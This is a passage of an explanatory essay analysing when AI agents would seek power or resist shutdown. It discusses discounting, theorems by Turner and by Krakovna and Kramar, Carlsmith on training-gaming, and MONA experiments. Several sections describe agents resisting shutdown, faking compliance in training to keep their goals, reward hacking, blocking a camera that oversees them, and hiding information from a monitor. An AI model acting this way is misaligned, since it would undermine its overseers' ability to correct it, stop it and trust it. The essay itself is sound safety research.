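### A break-even rule

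The same calculation applies to an agent that can spend time gaining power. Suppose the warehouse robot can sort one parcel per step forever. It could instead spend m steps taking over more conveyor belts without sorting anything, and then sort 1 + g parcels per step.

- carry on: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- invest: γᵐ(1 + g)/(1 − γ)

Investing is better when γᵐ(1 + g) is greater than 1. If the takeover lasts ten steps and doubles the robot's output, so that m = 10 and g = 1, γ has to be above 0.933, a horizon of about 15 steps. If it lasts a hundred steps, γ has to be above 0.993, a horizon of about 145.

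| Output after investing | Horizon needed, 10-step delay | Horizon needed, 100-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 105 steps | 1,050 steps |
| 2 times | 15 steps | 145 steps |
| 10 times | 4.9 steps | 44 steps |
| 100 times | 2.7 steps | 22 steps |

For long delays, the horizon needed is roughly m divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + g, where m is the delay and g is the gain. It is proportional to the delay but falls as the gain grows, and it is shorter than the delay once output rises more than about threefold. For example, a robot with a nominal horizon of 22 steps will work for a hundred steps without reward if its output then rises a hundredfold. It does so because exponential discounting never reduces the weight of a later reward to zero.

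With a hard cutoff, the robot instead counts the next H steps equally and ignores everything after them, so investing is worthwhile only when (H − m)(1 + g) is greater than H. If the delay is 100 steps, an investment that doubles output is worthwhile only if H is more than 200, and one that multiplies output by 100 still requires an H slightly above 101. No gain is large enough to make waiting past the cutoff worthwhile. For someone who wants a short-sighted agent, a cutoff is therefore a much firmer safeguard than a low γ, at least against very large gains.

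A takeover can be too risky to be worth attempting, however patient the robot is. If it succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot with nothing, the condition becomes pγᵐ(1 + g) > 1. A 50% chance of doubling the robot's output doesn't meet this condition for any γ below 1.

The rule also assumes that the robot gives something up. Turner shows that in deterministic environments, changing γ can alter the optimal action only where the agent could face a choice between less reward now and more later. A goal that rewards only one state never involves that choice, so the best plan at any γ between 0 and 1 is to reach that state as fast as possible and return as often as possible. If the robot were rewarded only for reaching a particular shelf, and not for accepting shutdown, avoiding shutdown would be optimal at every γ above 0, however distant the shelf.

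### Trained agents that face shutdown

Resisting shutdown often takes less patience than expanding, because an agent that accepts shutdown loses all its later rewards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a theorem about resisting shutdown. Because the theorem concerns trained agents, it covers only "training-compatible" goals, meaning the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal.

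One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the theorem, the agent reaches a new state from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. No reward is negative. One action shuts the agent down, and it then receives the shutdown state's reward once and nothing after that. The other actions lead to other new states, and the agent can keep returning to some of them. For each state it can keep returning to, Krakovna and Kramar count the visits it can make, discounting later visits more. If this discounted count is above 1, a given reward is worth more in that state than at shutdown.

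If a goal makes shutdown optimal, it must give shutdown a higher reward than it gives any state with a visit count above 1, or the agent would go to that state instead. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and one such state makes staying on the better choice, because the higher reward now belongs to a state the agent can visit repeatedly. The new goal still fits the training data, because the agent never saw either state in training. If n states have a visit count above 1, each goal that favors shutdown has n different counterparts that favor avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, excluding any that are indifferent.

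The discount factor determines n. If the agent first reaches a state at step d and stays there, the state's visit count is γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ). This count exceeds 1 when γ is greater than the solution of γᵈ⁻¹ + γ = 1, which is about 0.824 for d = 10 and 0.966 for d = 100. A discount factor of 0.966 corresponds to a horizon of about 30 steps, compared with 145 steps for the investment that doubled output after a hundred steps.

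Suppose the robot starts in an unfamiliar warehouse. It can reach three places at step 2, six more at step 10 and another ninety at step 100, and it can stay in any of them forever.

| γ | Planning horizon | Places with a visit count above 1 | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 steps | 0 | no guarantee |
| 0.7 | 3.3 steps | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9 | 90% |
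| 0.99 | 100 steps | 99 | 99% |

These high percentages at short horizons depend heavily on the assumption that shutdown gives reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' environment, the off state gives reward at every step, so its discounted visit count is 1/(1 − γ). When γ is below 1, any state that takes longer to reach has a lower count, so the swapping argument fails. Suppose γ is 0.9 and nine places are ten steps away, at the end of a corridor. If shutdown gives reward only once, at least 90% of goals avoid it. By the earlier formula, that share is about 65% when shutdown gives reward at every step and rewards are uniformly random.

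Which assumption fits depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that cares about its own score may have nothing more to gain after shutdown. But a goal about the world, such as the robot's goal of tidy shelves, can stay satisfied after the robot is off. The model that gives reward only once leaves out this continuing value and so overstates the case for resisting shutdown. Banning negative rewards also overstates it, since an agent that loses a little at every step may do better by stopping.

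Krakovna and Kramar list most of these assumptions themselves. They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, which is as hard to justify as giving every permutation of a reward function equal weight. Finally, they take the discount factor γ as given, although a trained system's horizon is a product of its training and nobody sets it directly.

### Do short episodes produce short-sighted goals?

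In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to optimize. This may differ from what engineers call an episode, such as one game of chess. He thinks people too quickly assume that a model that wants the kind of reward its training favored also wants as much of that reward as possible over all time. A model that cares only about reward within the episode has no reason to gain power that would be useful after the episode ends, unlike a model with what he calls a "beyond-episode goal".

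Training sometimes rewards a short-term goal and a long-term goal equally. Suppose a parcel-sorting robot trains in one-day episodes, and nothing it does today affects tomorrow. "Sort as many parcels as possible today" and "sort as many parcels as possible, ever" then call for the same behavior, so both goals are training-compatible. If today's actions affect tomorrow, a robot that gives up parcels today to sort more later earns less reward, so training selects against its long-term goal.

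That pressure disappears if the model infers that getting high reward now best serves its later goal. Carlsmith uses an example from Hubinger and colleagues in which a robot's goal is to reach location B, but its trainers reward it for going to A. There are two training episodes, then three deployment episodes. If the robot goes to B during training, its trainers modify it to go to A from then on. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can go to B in all three deployment episodes.

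We can apply the break-even method here, with δ as the weight the robot gives to each episode relative to the one before. Going to B at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth δ² + δ³ + δ⁴, so waiting is better when δ is above about 0.68. If the robot cares only about the current episode, δ is 0 and it has no reason to pretend. The example also relies on what Carlsmith calls the goal-guarding hypothesis, that a model which earns high reward in training will finish training with its goals intact enough to be worth protecting.

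Even if short episodes can't guarantee a short-sighted goal, training might at least avoid teaching long-term plans, and researchers have tested this.

### Myopic training in practice

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test a method that trains an agent to look only one step ahead. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, by taking several steps that only work together. For example, an agent might disable a check on its work and later earn reward that the check would have prevented. Like other ways of gaining power, disabling the check takes effort before it brings any reward.

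Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) credits an action only with its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. To keep the agent useful, it adds an approval score, an overseer's judgment of how much the action is likely to help later. The score must not depend on what actually happens later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the objective gives the agent an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

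In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

The second experiment used the same model to decide on loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewrite alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. A monitor that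 looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged them. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

The third experiment varies the horizon. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step ahead pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, short-horizon agents did worse at the task, but agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without blocking the camera.

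*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzed the released data from a version with a neural network. In that data, the ordinarily trained agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

This is good evidence that the horizon used in training can determine whether an agent learns to tamper with oversight. However, none of the three experiments measures whether agents resist shutdown or gather resources, and blocking a camera in a toy grid is only loosely similar to either. The theorem also describes the incentives in the training objective, which may differ from the goals a model ends up with. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers give a model a lasting "character", it might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

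The approval score can also reintroduce foresight. In the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, this time to steer the frozen copy. Even with an honest overseer, an agent that looks one step ahead will learn to acquire money or computers if the overseer approves of acquiring them because they will be useful later.

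MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, so designers have to keep each step small enough to judge. An agent trained with MONA will also miss good plans that nobody understands, because it learns only plans an overseer can appreciate. The researchers give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and experts at first took for a mistake. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

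In a follow-up, Heath tested whether the method still works without a perfect overseer. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behavior or to hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval score. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his results come from a single run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result therefore can't show whether imperfect approval is safe, but it suggests that approval good enough to teach the task may be hard to build.

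Other developers are working to train models on longer tasks. *h1* (2025) starts language models on short chains of reasoning and then extends them, because a model that begins with long problems almost never succeeds and so has little to learn from. *Marathoner* (2026) trains agents for very long tasks and adds a bonus of 0.5 when another language model judges that the agent did something highly valuable late in the task. Both methods aim to improve ability, but longer episodes also let training reward longer investments. Without discounting, an agent that takes m steps to double its output per step produces more in total only if the episode lasts more than 2m steps. Lengthening the episode from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore raises the limit on such investments from 50 steps to 500.

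## How well an agent must optimize before it seeks power

The break-even horizons hold for an agent that always finds and follows its best plan. Trained systems often do neither. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument also applies to agents that are far from optimal. Agents that choose noisily, settle for a good enough option or even minimize their own utility have the same tendency to keep options open. An agent that picks an outcome at random also has this tendency, so it is doubtful that the tendency amounts to seeking power.

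### The retargetability theorem

Turner and Tadepalli's example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. Going right leads to an apple or a cherry. The player's goal assigns a utility to each of the three possible outcomes. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them, and the six resulting goals form one orbit.

A decision procedure takes a goal and assigns a probability to each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, here death and the two fruits respectively. A goal favors A if it makes the procedure more likely to bring about an outcome in A than one in B. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations, such as swaps of two outcomes' utilities, each of which turns every goal that favors A into one that favors B. The new goals must be among those under consideration, and no two permutations may produce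 the same new goal, even from different starting goals.

The theorem is that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many goals favor B as favor A. The proof starts with all the goals in an orbit that favor A. Applying the first permutation to each of them gives an equally large collection of goals that favor B, because a permutation never turns two different goals into the same one. The other permutations give n − 1 more collections of the same size. None of these collections overlap, so the goals that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to one.

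For a player who maximizes utility, n is 2. Suppose death is worth 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0. Swapping death's utility with the apple's makes the apple best, and swapping it with the cherry's makes the cherry best. The only other way to assign these three utilities that makes death best gives the apple 0 and the cherry 5, and the same two swaps turn it into two more goals for which survival is best. Death is therefore best for two of the six possible goals, and survival is best for the other four.

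The proof doesn't assume that the agent maximizes anything. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a rule that has no utilities. It takes a number from 1 to 6, kills Pac-Man if the number is 1, and otherwise saves him. The rule is retargetable because swapping 1 for any other number changes the outcome from death to survival. A rule that killed him for every number would not be retargetable.

### Which decision rules it covers

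Turner and Tadepalli prove that the theorem applies to several standard models of choice:

- An optimal agent picks the outcome with the highest utility.
- An anti-optimal agent picks the outcome with the lowest.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T is a "temperature". The higher the temperature, the more random the choice.
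- A best-of-k agent draws k outcomes at random, possibly with repeats, and takes the best of them.
- A satisficing agent picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold.
- A quantilizing agent picks at random from the top fraction q of its options.

The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under each rule. Each column covers two of the six goals.

| Decision rule | Death is best | Death is in the middle | Death is worst |
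|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-optimal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Best of 3 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Quantilizing, top two-thirds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uniformly random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The anti-optimal agent has the same majority as the optimal one because minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative. The satisficer, with a threshold of 3, finds the outcomes worth 10 and 5 equally acceptable, so two goals favor survival, four produce a tie, and none favor death. The theorem ignores ties, so the satisficer still tends to stay alive.

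More generally, the theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes mixtures of such rules, such as satisficing half the time and maximizing the other half. The theorem requires that the larger set of outcomes contain n copies of the smaller one and that the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that favor particular outcomes regardless of their utility. For example, a system that imitates human players will still do what they did if the fruits are assigned new utilities. The result for quantilizers also requires that all options be equally likely before the agent ranks them. If a quantilizer starts from the plans that people usually make, power-seeking plans may already be rare, and the proof no longer applies.

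### Changing the temperature

The Boltzmann-rational agent is convenient for studying optimization strength because a single number, the temperature, takes it from perfect choice to pure chance. When death is worth 10 and the fruits 5 and 0, the probability of death is

e^(10/T) / (e^(10/T) + e^(5/T) + 1)

At T = 1 this is 0.993, and at T = 10 it is 0.51. The same formula with a different numerator gives the probability of death under the other goals.

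| Temperature | Death is best | Death is in the middle | Death is worst | Goals that favor survival | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 6 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 6 of 6 | 2/3 |

Survival becomes more likely than death under all six goals once T exceeds about 10.4. At this threshold, the probability of death is one half when death is the best outcome, so e^(10/T) = e^(5/T) + 1. Substituting x = e^(5/T) gives x² = x + 1, so x is about 1.618 and T is about 10.4.

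By the theorem's count, the agent's tendency to survive grows from four goals in six to all six as its choices get worse. But its average probability of survival stays at two thirds. The probabilities of the three outcomes always add up to 1, and across the six goals each outcome is best, middle and worst equally often, so each has an average probability of one third, and the agent survives in two of them. The same is true of every rule in the earlier table, and of any other rule that always picks something and has no built-in preference for one outcome. With 99 fruits instead of two, average survival would be 99% at every temperature.

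In this model, an agent's behavior depends more on its goal when it optimizes more strongly. At T = 1, the probability of survival ranges from under 1% to almost 100% depending on the goal, while at T = 100 it stays between 65% and 68%. If we know nothing about an agent's goal and treat all six goals as equally likely, learning that it chooses well gives us no reason to expect it to survive more often. If its designers have given it a goal that ranks shutdown first, they should want it to choose well, because at T = 10 such an agent still stays on about half the time.

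The effect of temperature also depends on the size of the utilities. Multiplying all the utilities by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so an agent that chooses almost at random between small rewards can choose very reliably between large ones at the same temperature.

### A tendency without pursuit

The random chooser satisfies the definition of retargetability only trivially, because no goal makes it favor death and so there is never a goal to redirect. It survives two times in three, so survival is likelier than death under every goal, which is the strongest possible result by the theorem's count. Yet it isn't pursuing survival or anything else, and survives this often only because two of the three outcomes involve being alive.

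A better sign of pursuit is how an agent's behavior changes with its goal. An optimal agent survives with probability 1 if its favorite outcome is the apple and 0 if its favorite is death, while the random chooser survives with probability two-thirds in both cases. The theorem is about how many goals lead to survival, so it can't distinguish an agent that survives to get the apple from one that survives by chance. Thorstad (2024) makes a related objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, placing this theorem among those that support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but not about pursuing power.

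The theorem is still relevant to safety. A strong optimizer given a randomly chosen goal would probably resist shutdown, and it would do so on purpose because of the way it chooses. The two-thirds figure, however, comes from the list of outcomes.

### Errors about outcomes and errors in actions

The random chooser is also more capable than it sounds, because it picks an outcome at random and then reliably brings it about. Whenever it picks a fruit, it has to get past the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

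Suppose that reaching either fruit takes 50 correct moves in a row, and that any wrong move leads to the ghost. If Pac-Man picks randomly between two moves at each step, he reaches a fruit less than once in a quadrillion games. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and then moves perfectly toward it reaches a fruit in two out of three games.

Between these extremes, the probability of completing the plan is the reliability of each step raised to the 50th power. The last column of the next table gives the average over the six goals for an agent that always aims at its favorite outcome. The agent aims at a fruit under four of the six goals, so the average is two-thirds of the probability of completing the plan.

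| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 95% | 8% | 5% |
| 99% | 61% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 63% |

In this example, optimization strength raises the average from almost zero toward two-thirds if the agent makes fewer mistakes on the way to the outcome it chose. Getting better at choosing between known outcomes leaves the average at two-thirds. The possibility of failure doesn't change which outcome the agent aims for here, because the agent dies whether it tries and fails or doesn't try.

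The change can also be abrupt. Suppose the agent picks each move by the Boltzmann rule, and the right move is always better than the wrong one by the same margin. Dividing the temperature by about 2.3 then raises the agent's reliability on each move from 95% to 99.9%, which raises the 50-step plan's chance of success from 8% to 95%.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and always fatal. An agent that can recover from mistakes does better. If an agent that is 95% reliable at each step repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would effectively be 99.5% reliable and would complete the 50-step plan 78% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 31% of the runs, something flagged an error but no response removed it. Since the sample contains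 only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, finds that a constant failure rate fits AI agents' results on one set of research-engineering tasks, but he leaves open whether it holds elsewhere.

Mistakes in carrying out actions usually affect whether an attempt to seek power succeeds much more than whether the agent makes one. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time makes its first mistake at step 20 on average, so it would usually complete a good part of a 50-step plan to disable its off switch before failing. A tester who recorded only successful attempts would see almost none and could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't want to disable the switch.

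### Better training and Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge to apply their theorem to learning systems. In this Atari game, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is very hard for AI agents because rewards are rare. The player starts on a platform above a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

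The theorem makes opposite predictions here depending on whether the agent's goal assigns rewards to first moves or to the situations it could reach later. If the agent will die unless it climbs down the ladder at once, four of its five first moves are fatal, so most goals of the first kind favor a fatal move. Most goals of the second kind favor climbing down, because most of the situations the agent could reach later lie beyond the ladder. The agent therefore tends to survive only with goals of the second kind. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions alone less worrying and less useful in practice.

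They then ask whether an agent leaves the first room. Suppose it is rewarded for what the screen shows at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if it leaves, because it can enter other rooms, carry other items and score other totals. If leaving makes n times as many screens possible as staying does, at least n times as many goals favor leaving as favor staying. But finding the best screen by exhaustive search would mean considering 5^1,000 sequences of moves, a number with about 700 digits, so a real system has to learn from a tiny fraction of them.

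The result for learning systems depends on how well they explore. Turner and Tadepalli consider training that rewards the agent at the end of an episode for each item it holds, weighted by the kind of item. DQN, a deep-learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No setting of the weights makes it leave, because it can't learn from rewards it never receives. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room.

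An algorithm that can also explore three neighboring rooms, one of which contains a sword, is retargetable. If it stays in the first room to get the key, the key must have more weight than the sword, and swapping those two weights makes it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, which records how to return to places it has found, can reach much more of the temple, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

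From this they speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, since much of what makes an algorithm impressive is that people can direct it to many different ends. Applying the same reasoning to the real world, they wrote that training an agent to complete a task was not dangerous in 2022, because the agent couldn't learn the complicated series of actions needed to stay switched on against its designers' wishes. On this account, that safety would disappear once agents could learn those actions.

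The argument fits the distinction between outcomes and actions. Most goals favor leaving the room, but DQN has no tendency to leave because it cannot find or carry out the steps. Better exploration makes the agent tend to do what most goals favor. Not every improvement in an algorithm has this effect. A stronger chess program, for example, still has only chess moves to choose from. The improvement must let the agent reach new outcomes, including some that require power.

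The argument also assumes that different rewards in training produce different goals in the trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli consider this plausible but speculative. They compare it to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change that person's priorities. They also warn that a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all.

None of this establishes how skilled an agent must be before it tends to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli expect that if a procedure keeps getting closer to one that tends to seek power, it will acquire that tendency after a finite number of steps, at least under mild conditions. They haven't proved this, and even a proof might not give the number of steps.

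### Power for an agent that doesn't know its options

In the cases so far, ignorance has only stopped an agent from getting what an optimal agent would want, but it can also change what is worth pursuing. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues point out that POWER sometimes gives odd results for real agents. For example, one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

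In one example, the agent has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From the start, half of the actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three final states instead of two. Suppose the agent counts only its long-run reward, and the final states' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The right is then worth 3/4 on average, and the left 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will practically never find the two rare final states on the right. As far as it can tell, the right leads to a single final state, with an expected reward of 1/2. The left is in fact better on average for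 this agent, because it would not be able to use the extra options on the right.

Turner and colleagues extend POWER to suboptimal agents by replacing the optimal policy in its definition with the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. This suboptimal POWER grows as the agent learns. Measured from the start of the example, it is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows of three final states, and 5/6 for one that knows of all five.

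Learning also changes which way the agent goes for most goals. The ignorant agent goes left for two-thirds of goals, because two of the three final states it knows of are there. An agent that knows everything goes right for three-fifths of goals. The retargetability theorem still applies to the ignorant agent if we count only the options it knows how to reach, and it then implies that the agent goes left for most goals.

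The effect doesn't depend on the absurdly large number of actions in this example. With a million actions, a thousand random tries on the right would have about a 0.2% chance of finding at least one of the rare ones, and a million tries would have about an 86% chance.

In practice, an AI system might be unable to earn money, hide, or maintain its own computers. Escaping from its operators would then leave it worse off under most goals, although an optimal agent in the same position would gain a great deal. If the system later learned to do these things, escape could become worthwhile without any change in its goal, so its earlier good behavior would be weak evidence about its later behavior. Turner and colleagues note that bounded agents can also gain power just by improving their own policies, which gives a system a reason to learn even when it can't yet make good use of resources.

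### Is the optimum a useful guide?

Richard Ngo, who led the work on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, took a more radical view in an online exchange with Turner, arguing that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". He wrote that a human with the optimal policy for reproducing would probably be born knowing an arbitrarily large amount of information, and that this does not help predict what actual people do.

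Turner replied that some training methods provably converge to the optimal policy, and that the optimal case is easier to solve first. He compared it to the physicist's spherical cow, a simple model to which one can later add the details that matter.

Ngo answered that the convergence proofs cover almost none of the methods that people use on hard problems, because those methods rely on neural networks. In an environment like the real world, he argued, the optimal policy would be impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find. He therefore thought that Turner was modeling something fundamentally different from skill. He compared an optimal policy, which lists the best action for every state, to a cheat sheet that looks like skill in very simple cases. He also thought that one could predict what an AI system would do without first understanding optimal behavior. He knew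 almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but he was still confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

Turner's best reply was that people can rule out some behavior by a smart agent even when they can't predict what it will do. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, people can already see that most goals do better if the agent stays on, so an agent smarter than people should see it too. He contrasted this with the bad argument that real agents will do whatever optimal agents do. If the laws of physics granted godlike powers to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions, optimal agents with almost any goal would perform it immediately, but that would be no reason to expect a real agent to find it.

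The contrast suggests that knowing a plan is optimal for most goals helps us predict what a limited agent will do if the agent can find the plan and carry it out. An agent may need only modest skill to avoid an obvious off switch, but it needs much more to acquire computers through a long covert plan. Turner's argument, however, applies only to agents that foresee the consequences of shutdown at least as well as people do.

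It also leaves out where goals come from, which was Ngo's final objection. The goals that neural networks learn may be very different from a random sample of reward functions. For example, training might easily produce agents that follow rules but rarely produce agents that plan toward outcomes. Few trained agents could then have goals that favor staying on, even if most reward functions do. Turner agreed that this mattered, but still thought the theorems helped show what a superintelligent agent would not do.

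He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that failing to listen had made his own work much less impactful. Elsewhere he has said that he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on power-seeking theory and sometimes imagines retracting one or both papers, mainly because they encourage readers to treat a reward function as a trained system's goal. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that use an internal utility function to choose among the plans they can represent. Applying the theorems to such an agent would require knowing what it values and which plans it can think of, and neither follows from the reward function used to train it.

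## Ways weak or short-sighted systems can still seek power

To seek power by calculation, an agent needs a goal that power would serve, the ability to find a plan for gaining it, and a planning horizon long enough to include the benefits. A system can also gather resources without calculating, because training rewarded it for doing so, or resist an interruption because it is copying people who did. Power may be useful before the current task ends, so a short horizon can be enough. Developers can also connect models that each look one step ahead into a system that plans for years.

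### Habits that training rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a learned habit, in which an agent collected more keys than it could use. The agent was trained to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward.

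Unlike a planner, which stops collecting keys when more would be useless, an agent that collects them out of habit continues as long as the situation resembles the ones where collecting was useful, whatever its discount factor. The habit can also be hard to spot in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to compare an agent whose only goal is chests with one that also treats keys as a goal in themselves. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two behave almost identically. The second agent makes long detours for keys only when they are plentiful.

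Short training episodes can even teach an agent to keep gathering resources it no longer needs. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid world where collecting an apple gives a reward of 1 and colliding with a monster gives -1. Shields give no reward, but an agent with a shield destroys any monster that runs into it. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learns to gather shields. In 200-step tests, it kept gathering them after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake, because it had experienced the world without monsters during training. Short episodes remove the reward for long-term investments, but here they also kept the agent from learning to stop gathering shields once the monsters were gone.

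Ngo and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen in much more advanced systems. Many real tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of tasks might consistently reinforce acquiring them, until the system pursues resources for their own sake.

### Could habits lead to a large bid for power?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the objection that advanced AI may not pursue one coherent goal. Its behavior might instead come from many competing rules of thumb, each triggered by a particular context. Model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts how likely a system is to take each action without giving it an explicit model of the world, might produce such systems.

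They reply that a network trained this way can still learn to plan internally, and that planning is useful enough to expect in any AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Even if the network can't plan, they argue, it can respond to incentives without being fully rational. Training selects heuristics because they are useful, and power is useful, so the selected heuristics may well include dangerous forms of power-seeking.

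The last step shows that this could happen, but not that it is likely. Training can reinforce only behavior that the system has tried. A robot that has earned reward a thousand times after picking up spare batteries has a habit of doing so, but it has never earned reward by seizing a power station. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the theorem that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions, but that theorem doesn't establish which heuristics training will reinforce. A large attempt to gain power may also involve hundreds of steps that earn no reward until the end, and habits built on quick rewards give a system little reason to keep going. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems run by heuristics may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, though they want evidence from complex environments.

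Habits can be costly. Carlsmith recounts a simulation of evolution by Ackley and Littman in which trees hid agents from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. But this habit was local, since the agents clung to the trees they had and did not plan to acquire more.

Ngo and colleagues point out that people grow up seeking the approval of those around them, and that some go on to seek it from millions of strangers through social media. These people learned the aim as a habit and use planning to find new ways to achieve it. A learned taste for resources is therefore most worrying in a system that can also plan, because such a system would seek power even when it had no other use for it.

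If habits stay local, developers should be able to remove them by adding training situations in which the habits fail. Sometimes a few such situations are enough. In CoinRun, where agents had learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. More variation was needed in a maze game where the reward was always in the top right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner when the researchers varied the reward's position within a small area around it, and stopped relying on the corner only when that area was quite large.

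Both fixes depended on knowing which habit to look for. Power-seeking poses a further problem because it often helps with the task. Ngo and colleagues warn that developers who penalize power-seeking whenever they see it, but still reward its results, may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where monitoring is weak.

Training might also instill the opposite habit of never evaluating plans for gaining power. Carlsmith compares a planner with this habit to most people, who rarely consider murder. But murder would seldom serve those people's goals, so they lose little by ignoring it. A planner with much to gain from power would have to keep overlooking something it was well placed to notice, and Carlsmith suspects that this would be delicate to train.

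### Imitating people

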